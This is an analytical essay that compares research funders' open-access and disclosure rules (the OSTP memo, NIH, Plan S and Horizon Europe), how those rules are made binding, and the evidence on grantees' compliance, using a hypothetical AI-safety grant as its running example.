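### One grant under four sets of rules

Suppose a university team receives a three-year grant to study safeguards on AI models. It publishes two papers in peer-reviewed journals and posts one preprint that it never submits to a journal. It tests a way to detect deceptive answers, finds no effect, and doesn't write up the experiment. It also builds an evaluation dataset of test questions and models' answers, which it doesn't use in either journal paper. The team discovers a way around a common safeguard that could help an attacker, and it keeps the method to itself.

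The table shows how each funder's rules would apply if that funder had paid for the work. For the OSTP memo, it shows the rules for an agency that has adopted only the compulsory parts, as written.

| Output | OSTP memo (2022) | NIH's paper and data policies | Plan S | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two journal papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preprint | No | Not the text; the data behind it if the approved plan includes them | No | Yes, under the general duty, which posting it helps to meet |
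| Null result | No | Not the finding; the data if the plan includes them | No | Yes, under the general duty, with no fixed deadline |
| Evaluation dataset | No fixed duty; agencies set their own approach | Yes, if the plan includes it, by the end of the award | Encouraged, not required | Yes, unless the team justifies withholding it in its data plan |
| Finding that could help an attacker | Only if it appears in a paper | Only if it appears in a paper; the data within the plan's limits | Only if it appears in a paper | Yes in principle, subject to security rules and legitimate interests |

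All four sets of rules cover the two journal papers, which the team wanted to publish anyway. Only Horizon Europe's rules cover the null result as a finding. Coverage of the papers would be less certain if the team had presented them at an AI conference. An agency following the OSTP memo could leave out conference papers, and NIH would require deposit only if the proceedings met its definition of a journal.

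Whether a team must share a dataset can depend on its data-sharing plan. NIH requires applicants to submit the plan with the application, when they may not know that they will build a new set of test questions. Researchers can update the plan during the award if NIH approves, but a team that would rather keep the questions private has little reason to propose an update.

A broad trigger makes the hazardous finding harder to withhold. Under rules that start from a paper, the team can keep the attack method private by not submitting it for publication. Horizon Europe's general duty covers everything the project learns, so the Commission has to rely on exceptions to keep dangerous material back. A funder that moves the trigger from papers to results therefore needs better exceptions than one that only wants papers to be free.

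### How much a different trigger could add

To take invented figures, suppose a research programme produces 100 results, researchers write up 60 of them as papers, and 90% of those papers comply with an open-access mandate. The public can then read 54 of the results. Perfect compliance would raise that only to 60, because the mandate does not apply to results that nobody wrote up. If the funder instead required grantees to disclose every result, and they complied for 80% of results, the public could read 80.

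The advantage depends on that 80%, because in this example a duty on every result does better than the existing mandate only if grantees obey it more than 54% of the time. In the inspector general's sample, 49% of trials reported on time, a rate that would leave the public slightly worse off than under the rule for papers. Counting late submissions raises the figure to 65%, and adding those the auditors found in February 2022 raises it to 86%. If these trials are a guide, a funder that switched the trigger from papers to results might leave the public slightly worse off at first but much better off once the late results arrived.

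A funder could also keep the rule for papers and add a duty to disclose everything else. If grantees disclosed even 49% of the 40 results without a paper, about 20 more would become public, for a total of about 74. Actual compliance might be lower, because researchers had already found these results too dull, awkward or laborious to write up.

The calculation treats all results as equally valuable, but a short summary of a failed experiment is worth less to a reader than a full paper. It also treats a paywalled paper as no more accessible than a result that nobody wrote up. Subscribers can read the paywalled paper, and other researchers can find out that it exists and email the author for a copy, but they can't ask for a null result they have never heard of.

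## How a funder makes the duty binding

A grantee has a duty to disclose only if a law or an agreement it has accepted imposes one. In all four cases, the award terms impose the duty. The cases differ in the authority behind those terms, and so in how easily an official can delay or drop them.

### From policy to grant agreement

NIH's mandate has the firmest basis because Congress told NIH to require deposit, in section 218 of the 2008 appropriations act. A second act extended the requirement to 2009 and every year after, as NIH explained when it revised the policy in 2024. Congress allowed the old embargo but did not require it, so NIH could end it without a new act, but it would need one to stop requiring deposit. The duty falls on the institution that holds the award, usually a university, which has to get its researchers to comply.

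OSTP's 2022 memo has no such law behind it. Nelson included a clause saying that the memo creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. Agencies report their progress to OSTP "when requested". Nelson asked for finished policies by the end of 2024, but several agencies missed the deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told auditors in February 2025 that it hadn't planned to write a new policy because its existing ones were largely sufficient. It decided that August to write one but hadn't issued it by April 2026, according to *Federal Research* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office.

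Each Plan S funder adopts its own policy, so the coalition could act without waiting for legislation, but its members ended up with different rules, including when they took effect. In *Galvanising the Open Access Community*, a study that cOAlition S commissioned, de Castro, Herb and colleagues (2024) found that many of the researchers bound by those rules have never heard of Plan S.

Horizon Europe makes open access binding through both a law and a contract. Article 39 of Regulation 2021/695, which set up the programme, contains the open-access requirement but leaves the detailed terms to the grant agreement. The European Commission can therefore revise those terms during the programme, but it cannot drop the requirement unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments change the regulation.

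A ministry that wanted AI safety results disclosed could start by requiring disclosure in its award terms, as the Plan S funders did for open access, and apply those terms from its next call for proposals. But a later minister could remove them just as quickly. If the ministry expected companies to lobby against the duty, it would have good reason to ask for a statute as well.

### Why a grantee can deposit a paper that a publisher wants to own

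Whether a paper can be deposited depends on which agreement the grantee signs first. A journal usually asks for copyright or an exclusive licence after accepting a manuscript. By then the grantee has already given the funder certain rights, so the publisher can acquire only the remaining rights.

In the United States, these rights come from a government-wide regulation on grants, *§ 200.315 Intangible property* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. A university owns the work it produces under a grant and may claim copyright in it. But the funding agency keeps a permanent, free licence to reproduce, publish or use the work "for Federal purposes", and may authorise others to do so. The licence is non-exclusive, so the author can still offer the paper to a journal. The regulation also lets agencies require grantees to put such works in public repositories. SPARC's *2026 OMB Proposed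 Updates to 2 CFR Part 200* (2026) describes the agency's licence as a "prior license" that takes priority over any later contract with a publisher.

NIH obtains the licence twice. The institution grants it by accepting the money, as the Notice of Award states. The author grants it again when uploading the manuscript to PubMed Central, in wording that NIH (2024) published with its new policy. The second grant is useful because the university holds the award, but academics often own the copyright in their papers. NIH also suggests a sentence that authors can put in a manuscript to warn the journal, but it doesn't ask for proof that they did. NIH claims rights only over the accepted manuscript and leaves the final published article to the publisher.

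When NIH consulted on its draft, many commenters supported the licence and many opposed it, and some questioned its legal basis. NIH removed a phrase that would have let it "create derivative works", which critics feared could damage the scientific record. It also turned down requests to give the public full reuse rights. Anyone can read a manuscript in PubMed Central, but they may need further permission to translate or republish it.

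Funders in Plan S get around the publisher with a condition in their grants. Under their rights retention strategy, the author applies an open licence, normally CC BY, to the accepted manuscript and tells the journal so on submission. If the journal publishes the paper, it does so knowing the licence already exists, and the author can post the manuscript on the day of publication. The licence covers everyone, not just the funder, so readers can do more with the text than under NIH's policy. Some universities, notably in Britain, have since extended the idea to all their researchers' papers, whoever paid for them. According to de Castro and colleagues, these universities followed a template based on a policy Harvard adopted in 2008, under which researchers give the university a non-exclusive licence to share their work.

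Publishers cannot cancel an earlier licence, but they can decline to publish the paper. In February 2021 more than 50 publishers signed a joint statement that they could not support the rights retention route, because a free copy on the day of publication would replace the article they were selling. In response to the new American rules, almost all the commercial publishers GAO interviewed said they would offer only paid options to authors who cannot accept an embargo, and *Nature* already directs such authors to its paid option. One commercial publisher still allowed immediate deposit without a fee, and one non-profit expected libraries to keep subscribing despite immediate deposit. These are mostly statements of intent from companies with an interest in deterring the policy. Even so, NIH's assurance that deposit is free is of limited help to an author whose preferred journal won't take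 the paper on those terms.

De Castro and colleagues report that some library consortia are trying to negotiate rights retention into their contracts with publishers, so that authors no longer have to raise it for each paper.

Copyright should be a smaller obstacle in AI safety, where many authors already post their papers and a report to a funder involves no publisher. A company that works with the grantee is a more likely obstacle. Here too, it matters which agreement the university signs first. If it accepts a grant with a disclosure duty and then brings in a company, the company joins a project whose results the university has already promised to release. If the university has already signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, it may have no right to make that promise. A funder would need to ask applicants about such agreements before making the award.

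The American licence also covers much more than the papers agencies currently ask for. It applies to any copyrighted work a grantee develops under an award, which would include code, test questions or an unpublished report. The same regulation separately gives the government the right to obtain and publish data produced under an award. Because the American licence mentions public repositories, it leaves less room for dispute than DSIT's vaguer one.

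A few agencies require more. Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) points out that since at least 2021 the Department of Labor has required grantees to put an open licence on the intellectual property they produce under its discretionary awards. The Department of Education has similar requirements. An agency that funded AI evaluations could require the same for datasets and code. But a licence covers only work that exists, so this requirement would not make grantees write up failed experiments.

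The regulation also lets a member of the public use the Freedom of Information Act to request the data underlying a grant's published findings, if the government used those findings to develop a rule with the force of law. The grantee must supply the data if the agency asks. Findings count as published if the agency has publicly cited them in developing the rule, even if no journal has printed them. A regulator that relied on a grant-funded test to justify limits on AI models could therefore expose the data behind the test. But trade secrets and commercial information are exempt, which might protect much of what a company had contributed.

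### The American rollout in 2026

GAO reviewed nine agencies and reported in May 2026 that seven had updated their plans or policies in response to the OSTP memo. Five of the seven fully met the parts of the guidance that GAO checked. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture fell short because their plans did not explain how others may reuse the papers.

OSTP's guidance does not distinguish between plans and policies, but agencies do. An NIH official told GAO that a plan sets out what the agency intends, while a policy puts the requirements into effect. GAO accepted either document, whereas SPARC counted only agencies whose updated rules were in force. The Department of Defense published a plan in December 2024 but had no policy by May 2026, so it did well in GAO's review while SPARC listed it as behind.

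| Agency | GAO's review, May 2026 | SPARC's list, 4 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Policy; fully met the guidance | In effect since 1 July 2025, for new and existing awards |
| Department of Energy | Policy; fully met the guidance | In effect since 1 October 2024, for new and existing awards |
| NSF | Plan; did not cover reuse rights | In effect since 22 January 2026, for new awards only |
| Department of Defense | Plan; fully met the guidance | Plan but no policy |
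| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Not reviewed | Plan but no policy |
| Department of Homeland Security | Not reviewed | No updated plan or policy |

*The dates refer to the rules for papers.*

GAO compared documents with guidance, and a well-written plan can meet that guidance before it binds any grantee. SPARC's list is more useful for finding out whether a new paper will be free to read on the day it appears. Its categories are not fully distinct, though, because a few agencies, such as the Administration for Children and Families, treat their plan as their policy.

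The difference matters for AI because Defense funds research on advanced computing, software and how people interact with machines. NSF and the Department of Energy also fund computing research, and both have rules in effect. GAO's descriptions are too broad to show how much of this research concerns AI safety.

The Defense Department has the legal power to require immediate deposit in future awards. Its standard award terms, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Intangible Property (PROP Article VI)*, implement the government-wide regulation on grantees' work, including its provision on copyright. Until the department uses that power, its grantees are presumably under the policy it adopted after the 2013 memo.

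GAO made 11 recommendations, some about costs, to the nine agencies. It cannot order agencies to act, but it can criticize them before Congress. Four agencies agreed with the recommendations and five had no comments. NSF officials said they would address reuse rights in the next edition of the agency's guide for applicants and grantees.

The policy continued after the change of administration in January 2025. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which lists transparency among nine principles for federally funded research. A month later OSTP issued guidance that lists open-access journals and public data repositories as ways to make research transparent, and gave agencies 60 days to write implementation plans. According to SPARC, agencies used their plans to show how their public access rules served the order.

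The order mainly gave agencies a second reason to continue, this time from the new president. It did not replace the 2022 memo or set a new deadline for papers. NIH had announced its early start date in April, before the order, so the order does not explain that date. SPARC notes that a few agencies have paused their policies while they wait for more guidance from the administration.

Another of the nine principles is that science should accept negative results as positive outcomes. This is more directly relevant to unreported AI experiments than anything in the 2022 memo. But the principle is addressed to agencies, so it does not oblige a grantee to report a failed experiment unless an agency makes it a grant condition.

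On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and 41 other agencies and departments proposed new government-wide rules for grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). At present OMB issues guidance and agencies adopt it. Under the proposal, OMB's text would be binding regulation, and later changes would take effect without each agency adopting them. If a future administration put public access or a disclosure duty into the text, that requirement would not depend on agency adoption, the step at which Defense and NIST have stalled.

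OMB may not have this power. Authors Alliance expects that courts may have to decide, and notes that judges in disputes over frozen grant money have read the relevant statute as giving OMB only an oversight role. The proposal would leave the government's licence unchanged but restrict the use of grants for publishing fees. According to the University of Michigan, it would also have senior political appointees review discretionary awards before agencies issue them, and would give agencies more freedom to terminate grants. That freedom would help agencies act against grantees that withhold results, but it would also make it easier to punish grantees for unwelcome results. This is a serious drawback in a field where findings can embarrass a government or a favoured company.

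OMB had aimed for the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. In July all Senate Democrats called on OMB to withdraw the rule, and the Republican senator Susan Collins asked it to withdraw several sections, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In September Congress blocked the rule until at least 11 December in a stopgap spending law. The rule was still a proposal on 7 December (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*).

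### When a new rule reaches the first papers

A rule can be in force for years before it affects much research. Just under half of the funders in cOAlition S applied their Plan S policies only to grants from new calls for proposals. De Castro and colleagues estimate that it then takes about a year to award the first grants and another year for the first papers to appear. A policy that began on 1 January 2021 would therefore produce its first papers around the end of 2022. Their study covered papers published up to 2023, so it included few papers under such policies, and they warned that it was too early to judge Plan S on numbers alone.

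Other members chose faster starting points. A funder that applies the rule from the award date saves about a year. One that applies it from the date of manuscript submission can see results within months, because the rule then covers research that is already finished. UKRI applied its rule to papers submitted from 1 April 2022, and the University of Strathclyde released its first article under the rights retention route five months later, on 1 September.

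NIH decides whether its 2024 policy covers a paper by the date a journal accepts the manuscript, regardless of when the grant was awarded. Some commenters wanted the policy to apply only to new awards. NIH refused because two policies would then have run side by side for years, with some new papers free immediately and others under embargo, and universities would have had to track which grant each paper came from. NSF's grantees now face roughly that situation, since its new rule covers only awards made from January 2026.

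An AI safety funder could not copy NIH's approach so easily. NIH's existing grantees already had to deposit their papers, and the new policy only removed the delay. A funder that introduced a duty to report unpublished results would be asking its current grantees for something they had never agreed to. Unless their agreements allowed such a change, the funder would have to wait for new awards or offer current grantees something in return, such as an extension.

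The wait could be shorter than two years, though, because much of the delay under Plan S comes from long projects and slow journals. If projects lasted four to six months, as AISI recommended for its own grants, and the duty to disclose began with a result instead of a paper, the first disclosures could arrive within a year of the first awards.

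## Monitoring, sanctions and the compliance record for papers

NIH asked grantees to deposit their papers in 2005, required them to do so from 2008, and in 2013 began to delay grants when papers were missing. The funder, the repository and the maximum embargo stayed the same throughout, so this sequence is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of an open-access mandate. Studies that compare funders cover far more papers, but the funders differ in so many ways that it is harder to tell what affects compliance.

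### From a request to a requirement at NIH

Under the voluntary policy, which began in May 2005, NIH encouraged grantees to send their accepted manuscripts to PubMed Central. By November, NIH's data showed that fewer than 5% of grantees were complying, and an NIH-appointed advisory group recommended making submission mandatory. *Update on the NIH Public Access Policy* (NNLM, 2006) reports that NIH put the compliance rate below 4% in a report sent to Congress early in 2006. Money was not the main obstacle. NIH was spending $1 million a year to handle submissions and expected full compliance to cost $3.5 million, or about $44 a paper using its later estimate that its grants produce 80,000 papers a year.

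Grantees also had a way to comply. For the voluntary policy, NIH had built an online submission system and let publishers upload manuscripts in bulk. Its staff held dozens of meetings with publishers, universities and patient groups. After almost three years, NIH had collected 19% of the papers it was aiming for (NIH 2009). Congress then told NIH to make deposit compulsory, and the new rule covered papers accepted from 7 April 2008. Over the next five months, NIH received an estimated 56% of each month's papers. Deposits rose from about 1,300 a month to about 3,700.

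| Period | Policy | Rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | Voluntary | Below 4% | Compliance with NIH's request, apparently by grantees themselves |
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Voluntary | 19% | Papers NIH collected from all sources, including publishers |
| April to August 2008 | Compulsory | 56% | Estimated share of each month's papers that reached NIH, including those still under embargo |
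| End of 2008 | Compulsory | 49% | Compliance rate from official reports |
| End of 2009 | Compulsory | 70% | Compliance rate from official reports |
| Early 2012 | Compulsory | 75% | Eligible papers in PubMed Central |
| April 2014 | Compulsory, with delayed grants | 82% | NIH's compliance rate, as the press reported it |

The percentages were calculated in different ways. The figure for early 2006 seems to leave out papers that publishers sent in, while the 19% includes them. The 56% counts submissions, and NIH expected most of those papers to stay closed until 2009 because of the embargo. The 49% for the end of 2008 is lower than the 56% for that summer, possibly because it includes the months before the rule began. NIH also got better at tracing papers to its grants, which would tend to lower the measured rate by increasing the number of papers due. But these differences are too small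 to explain a jump from 19% to around half within a year.

Other things changed in 2008 besides the requirement. In June NIH let lead researchers delegate the whole submission to a co-author and gave publishers more control over release dates. In August it released a tool for looking up reference numbers in bulk, and in September it reminded grantees of the rule and told them how it would monitor them. University libraries began to teach academics how to comply. The test therefore compares a requirement that came with a good deal of help with a request that came with somewhat less.

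Publishers also did much of the depositing. In a 2012 comment on a blog post by Richard Poynder, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60% of the manuscripts in PubMed Central came from journals that deposit on their authors' behalf. NIH told Poynder, who had asked about its compliance rate, that publishers do this to gain the archive's visibility, to offer their authors a service, or to control which version appears there. A rate of 75% therefore partly measures how willing publishers were to cooperate, and is weaker evidence than it seems of how many researchers deposited papers because a grant required it.

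### How NIH found the missing papers

A requirement is weak if the funder cannot tell who has ignored it. From 25 May 2008, seven weeks after the rule took effect, researchers citing their own NIH-funded papers in an application, proposal or progress report had to include each paper's reference number from PubMed Central or the submission system. Researchers list their papers in these documents to show that they have used the money well, so officials could spot a missing deposit by looking for an entry without a number instead of searching the literature.

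Cameron Neylon, an open-access specialist who responded to Poynder's post, thought this link between reporting and deposit was the basic reason NIH did better than Wellcome, the British medical charity, though he added that he had not seen the system in action. Poynder suggested other reasons: NIH is larger and so may carry more authority, it had been more active in chasing grantees, and it allowed publishers a 12-month embargo while Wellcome allowed six months.

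The compliance check relies on the grantee's own list of papers. A grantee can avoid it by leaving a paper out, but then has less to show for the grant and in any later application the paper would have helped. Grantees therefore have a real reason to list published papers. A failed experiment adds little to an application, so a funder of AI safety research could not expect grantees to list their unwelcome results in the same way.

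### Delayed grants and withheld payments

NIH could punish grantees from the start because deposit was part of the award terms. It could add special conditions to a grant or temporarily bar a grantee from new awards, but in practice its institutes sent letters. When Poynder asked in 2012 how many letters they had sent and how many grantees had faced a harsher penalty, NIH replied that it did not collect such statistics.

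In November 2012 Sally Rockey, who ran NIH's office for research outside the agency, announced that NIH would delay funding when any paper from the research did not comply with its open-access policy. Bob Grant reported in *NIH To Enforce OA Policy* that NIH had until then enforced the policy loosely, if at all. The delays began in July 2013. By April 2014 the compliance rate had risen from 75% to 82%, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014).

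The delays' share of that rise depends on what would have happened without them. The rate had grown from 70% at the end of 2009 to 75% in March 2012, a little over two points a year. At that pace it would have reached nearly 80% by April 2014 without any new penalty, which leaves two or three points for the delays. If growth had stalled at 75%, as Poynder suspected, the delays could account for all seven points. Counting the delayed grants would have helped settle the question, but NIH still kept no record of them.

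Wellcome measured compliance with its open-access requirement, which dated from 2006. In March 2012 only 55% of the papers it funded complied, which its head of digital services, Robert Kiley, called unacceptable. In the year to April 2014 Wellcome withheld 63 grant payments over papers that were not open access, and its compliance rate reached 69%.

The share of papers that broke Wellcome's open-access rule fell from 45% to 31%, a drop of just under a third. NIH's share fell from 25% to 18%, a little more than a quarter. Wellcome's drop was twice as large in percentage points, but it also had more room to improve. The two large funders therefore saw rather similar results with similar penalties at about the same time. Neither had a comparison group of grantees who faced no penalty, and free access was becoming more common across science in those years, so the evidence is consistent with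 a modest effect but can't prove one.

Wellcome funds thousands of papers a year, so the 63 withheld payments can have directly affected only a small share of them. If the penalty did cause a rise of 14 points, most of it must have come from researchers who heard about the risk and deposited their papers in time. It also helped that the penalty was mild enough to use, since it held up one grant only until someone uploaded a manuscript. NIH was more reluctant to impose penalties over unreported clinical trials, because officials thought a restriction would cut off a whole institution.

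On 1 July 2025, NIH ended the embargo for newly accepted manuscripts, according to the University of Maine's *NIH Public Access Policy Mandating Zero Embargo Now in Effect*. No compliance rate for the new rule appears to be public yet. The author's task has barely changed, but publishers have less reason to deposit manuscripts that will be free immediately. If publishers stop depositing them, the compliance rate could fall even if researchers are as willing to comply as before.

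### Rates across funders and fields

Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published the first large comparison of funders in *Nature* in October 2018. They identified more than 1.3 million papers covered by the mandates of 12 funders in Europe and North America. About two-thirds were free to read. The rate was around 90% for NIH and Wellcome and 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, according to the opening of the study, quoted in *New Article* (Price, 2018). *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (Wareham, 2018), a summary of the study, reports that about half of the free papers were available both in a repository and on the journal's site.

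Wellcome's 90% comes from Larivière and Sugimoto, who counted every paper that anyone could read free of charge, wherever it was. A funder monitoring compliance may also check whether the paper is in the right repository, under the right licence and on time, so its own figure will usually be lower. The 90% should therefore not be read as a rise of 21 points since 2014.

The two other main Canadian funders also did poorly. Winter reports in *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* that about half of the papers from the country's health research funder were open within a year of publication, as were about a quarter of those from its natural sciences and engineering funder. Canadian policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months, so some of the closed papers may have met the rule later.

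Compliance was almost complete in biomedicine, clinical medicine and health research, and lower in chemistry, engineering and the social sciences. Larivière and Sugimoto found that rates followed the funder more than the field, which they called a "funder effect", so the difference may not simply reflect medical researchers being more used to sharing. Canada's health research funder, for example, had much lower compliance than NIH, even allowing for papers still under embargo. This suggests that a funder can get high compliance even in a field with weak habits of disclosure if it runs the mandate well.

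In 2026, Céspedes and colleagues, including Larivière, identified 5.3 million papers that 36 funders in 20 countries had supported since 2009, and compared them with more than 20 million others, some with different funders and some with no reported funding. Papers supported by the 36 funders were more often open than the rest in every broad field except the arts and humanities. From 2020, the open share rose steeply in all groups, including papers with no reported funding.

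Céspedes and colleagues conclude that Plan S and publishers' contracts with libraries strongly influenced this growth, especially in Europe. The evidence for Plan S's influence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The jump came in 2020, a year before most Plan S policies took effect, and a funder's mandate does not apply to unfunded papers. Publishers also made many papers temporarily free during the COVID-19 pandemic. Contracts with libraries are a more plausible cause, because they often cover all of a university's authors, funded or not. Plan S may have encouraged such contracts and so helped researchers it did not cover, but a count of open papers cannot separate that effect from other causes.

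The study has two other limits as a measure of compliance. It recorded only whether each paper was free in 2025, which does not distinguish a paper that opened two years late from one that opened on the day of publication. It also did not examine the details of each funder's policy, so it cannot show which rules work better.

The share of papers that were open varied widely by journal, even under the same funder's rules. For three Brazilian funders, between 41% and 47% of papers in the journals of seven large publishers were open, compared with about 70% of papers published elsewhere.

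### The Plan S evaluation

The most careful attempt to work out what a mandate added is the 2024 study that cOAlition S commissioned. De Castro and colleagues wanted to know how many more papers were open because of Plan S, which meant estimating what would have happened without it. They used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the open share among papers from Plan S funders and subtracts the change among papers from other funders over the same period:

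effect = (members' share after − members' share before) − (others' share after − others' share before)

If members' open-access share rises by 8 percentage points and non-members' by 10, the estimated effect is minus 2 points, even though members improved. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of whatever was increasing open access everywhere.

In the full version, the researchers estimated the probability that a paper is open from three indicators: whether it appeared after the policy began, whether a Plan S funder paid for it, and whether both are true. The third gives the effect of Plan S. When they pooled several funders, they replaced the indicator for Plan S funding with a separate constant for each funder, to absorb lasting differences such as a long tradition of open access. They also allowed for the tendency of papers in the same journal to be open or closed together.

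The researchers compared a group of five Plan S funders with two other groups. The Plan S group consisted of the Austrian Science Fund, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the United States, Poland's National Science Centre, the Dutch Research Council and UKRI. The control group had little or no connection with Plan S and consisted of the national funders of Chile and China and a New Zealand ministry. The third group had similar policies but did not belong to the coalition: the German Research Foundation, the Flemish research council and the US National Cancer Institute, part of NIH. The "before" period ran from 2015 to 2020 and the "after" period from 2021 to 2023, with later starting dates for Howard Hughes and UKRI.

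| Type of open access | Plan S funders against the control group | Plan S funders against funders with similar policies |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | Slower growth | Slower growth |
| Fully open-access journals | No clear difference | Slower growth |
| Hybrid journals | Faster growth | Slower growth |
| Repository copies | Weaker | Weaker |

Overall, the study found no measurable gain from Plan S. De Castro and colleagues offer two main reasons why a real effect might not show up.

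One problem with the comparison is a ceiling effect. Most Plan S funders already had open-access shares above 80% before 2021, and a funder at 90% can gain at most 10 points under any new rule. Funders outside Plan S started lower and could rise faster. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of points without the policy, and the ceiling makes that hard to believe.

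The other reason is that few of the papers published by 2023 came under the new policies. cOAlition S (2024) stressed this point when it released the study and passed on the researchers' advice to repeat it in five to ten years.

Poland's National Science Centre looks like the exception. It was the only one of the five that started with a large share of closed papers, and that share fell from 42.3% before Plan S to 25% afterwards. Its open share grew faster than those of all three control funders. De Castro and colleagues take this as a sign that Plan S had a clearer effect where there was more room for one.

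The dates make that reading doubtful. The Polish funder applied its policy only to grants from new calls, so the first papers under it were not due until around the end of 2022. The 25% is an average for 2021 to 2023, so most of the papers counted probably came from older grants that the policy did not cover. Polish researchers may have changed their habits early because they knew the policy was coming, or because universities and publishers had signed contracts that made open access easy. Either could be an indirect result of Plan S without showing that the grant condition itself made researchers comply.

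The growth in hybrid journals supports the second explanation. Library consortia in countries such as Austria, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed many "transformative" agreements, which combine a subscription with open-access publishing for an institution's authors. An author under such an agreement can choose open access in a familiar journal without paying or depositing anything. Germany's main funder is not in cOAlition S, but German universities had similar national contracts, and the funder outpaced every Plan S member in hybrid publishing. These agreements also help explain the poor result for repositories, because the databases count a paper as a repository copy only if the journal has not made it free.

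Differences in funder size also distort the pooled results. UKRI funds more papers each year than the other four Plan S funders together, and its policy started late. The National Natural Science Foundation of China dominates the control group, and the German Research Foundation dominates the group with similar policies. When the researchers compared funders one by one, the Austrian, Polish and Dutch funders and UKRI all increased their share of open-access papers faster than the Flemish council and the National Cancer Institute did. The negative result in the comparison with funders that have similar policies mainly reflects the German Research Foundation's results.

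The evaluation makes it hard to credit Plan S with much of the increase in open papers up to 2023, though it does not establish that the mandate failed. The finding is easier to trust because the coalition paid for the study and had good reason to hope for a better result.

The researchers also found that Plan S funders had done little to check on their grantees. An open-science expert told them that funders in general are bad at monitoring their own policies. Monitoring is difficult partly because public databases often lack information on who funded a paper and do not capture the finer terms of each policy. De Castro and colleagues recommend adding a section on "responsible publishing" to grantees' reports, which would bring Plan S closer to NIH's practice since 2008.

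### Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe

Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, also required grantees to make their papers open, but allowed a delay of 6 to 12 months. *Monitoring the open access policy of Horizon 2020*, a European Commission report by three research organisations, found that 83% of the programme's peer-reviewed papers were open. The rate rose from 65% for papers published in 2014 to 86% for those published in 2019. Horizon 2020 ranked 12th among 47 funders that cover many disciplines, ahead of the US National Science Foundation but behind some of the largest funders in the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium.

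The European Research Council, which funds mostly academic work, had one of the highest rates in the programme, and the part called Industrial Leadership had one of the lowest. If company involvement is the reason, AI safety projects that bring universities and companies together could also have low rates, though differences between fields could also explain the gap.

The Commission tracks papers through OpenAIRE, an automated service that gathers records from repositories, and through an online portal where grantees report their own publications. But grantees tend to stop reporting when the project ends, although many papers appear after that, and the details they enter are often unusable. Repositories do not always record when a paper became free to read. In many cases the Commission's project officers could not tell whether a grantee had met the deadline. The 83% figure is therefore a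 good estimate of how many papers are free to read, but not of how many became free on time.

Licences were a weak point too. Only 49% of the programme's publications carried a Creative Commons licence. Another 33% had publishers' own licences, which restrict automated analysis of the text, and the remaining 18% had none. Horizon Europe normally requires a CC BY licence, so many papers that counted as open under the old programme would not comply with the new one's rules.

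The Commission can cut a grantee's funding for breaking the rules. Under Horizon 2020, the reduction for a breach could reach 10% of costs, according to the *2019 Factsheet OA Publishing H2020* (2019), and other sanctions were available. There is little sign that this threat drove compliance. The Commission's study found that projects became more compliant as they went on, and attributed this mainly to project officers, who explained the rules, gave feedback and helped grantees comply before the project closed. The summary of its findings mentions no grant reductions. This evidence comes from interviews and similar sources, so it is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the Commission having reached 83% compliance through reminders and support, while penalties remained available.

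Only early figures exist for Horizon Europe. By the time of the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), grantees had reported 10,222 publications and described more than 79% of them as open access, compared with 69.8% for Horizon 2020 at the same stage. The Horizon Europe count includes articles without peer review, and the Commission had not finished checking it against outside data. The count is also small and likely to grow, since Horizon 2020 eventually produced about 245,000 peer-reviewed papers, 43% of them reported in 2021 or later, after the programme's funding period had ended.

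Open access has also grown outside the programme. In the EU's research scoreboard, 66.5% of all publications were open in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research boosts open access but scientific impact declines over 13 years*. Horizon Europe's rate is perhaps 13 percentage points higher, and some of that difference may come from the kind of researcher who wins EU grants.

### What the successful funders had in common

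According to Céspedes and colleagues' summary, Larivière and Sugimoto linked high compliance to four features: a concentration on health research, monitoring with financial consequences, a rule against delaying deposit, and a dedicated repository. NIH had all four by 2013, so it is a strong example of their combined use but poor evidence of how much each contributed. Larivière and Sugimoto's study covered only 12 funders, which left little chance of separating the features' effects statistically.

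Providing a repository is not enough to get researchers to deposit their papers. Canada's health research funder had one modelled on NIH's, but it received only 4% of the studies the funder supported. The funder took the site offline in February 2018 because it was used too little to justify an expensive upgrade. NIH's own repository was nearly as empty in the first year of the agency's voluntary policy.

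Reporting may not be enough either. Larivière pointed out that NIH and Wellcome required researchers to link to the open versions of their papers in their final reports, and said that Canadian funders did not. Winter corrected him, noting that the Canadian health funder did ask for links, but that it was unclear what would happen to a researcher who had none. Its compliance rate of about half suggests that asking for links has limited effect when the answer has no consequences. But this figure comes from one funder and covers only the first year after publication.

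Researchers are more likely to deposit a paper if the rule applies when the journal accepts or publishes it, probably because they are still working on the project and have the file available. A funder can require prompt deposit and still allow an embargo. NIH reached about 90% compliance while letting publishers keep papers closed for a year, because authors had to deposit at acceptance and only the release was delayed. A funder that needed to withhold sensitive AI results for a period could likewise collect them immediately and release them later.

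Rewards can work alongside penalties. In the United Kingdom, compliance at four research councils rose by 20% or more between 2009 and 2016. Larivière and Sugimoto expected a further rise because the 2021 national assessment of university research would consider only open-access publications. A paper that does not count hurts the whole department, so the university has its own reason to make sure academics deposit their papers. Smaller rewards are less promising. Researchers at the University of Calgary tested digital badges for compliant papers and found that an easy-to-use repository mattered more.

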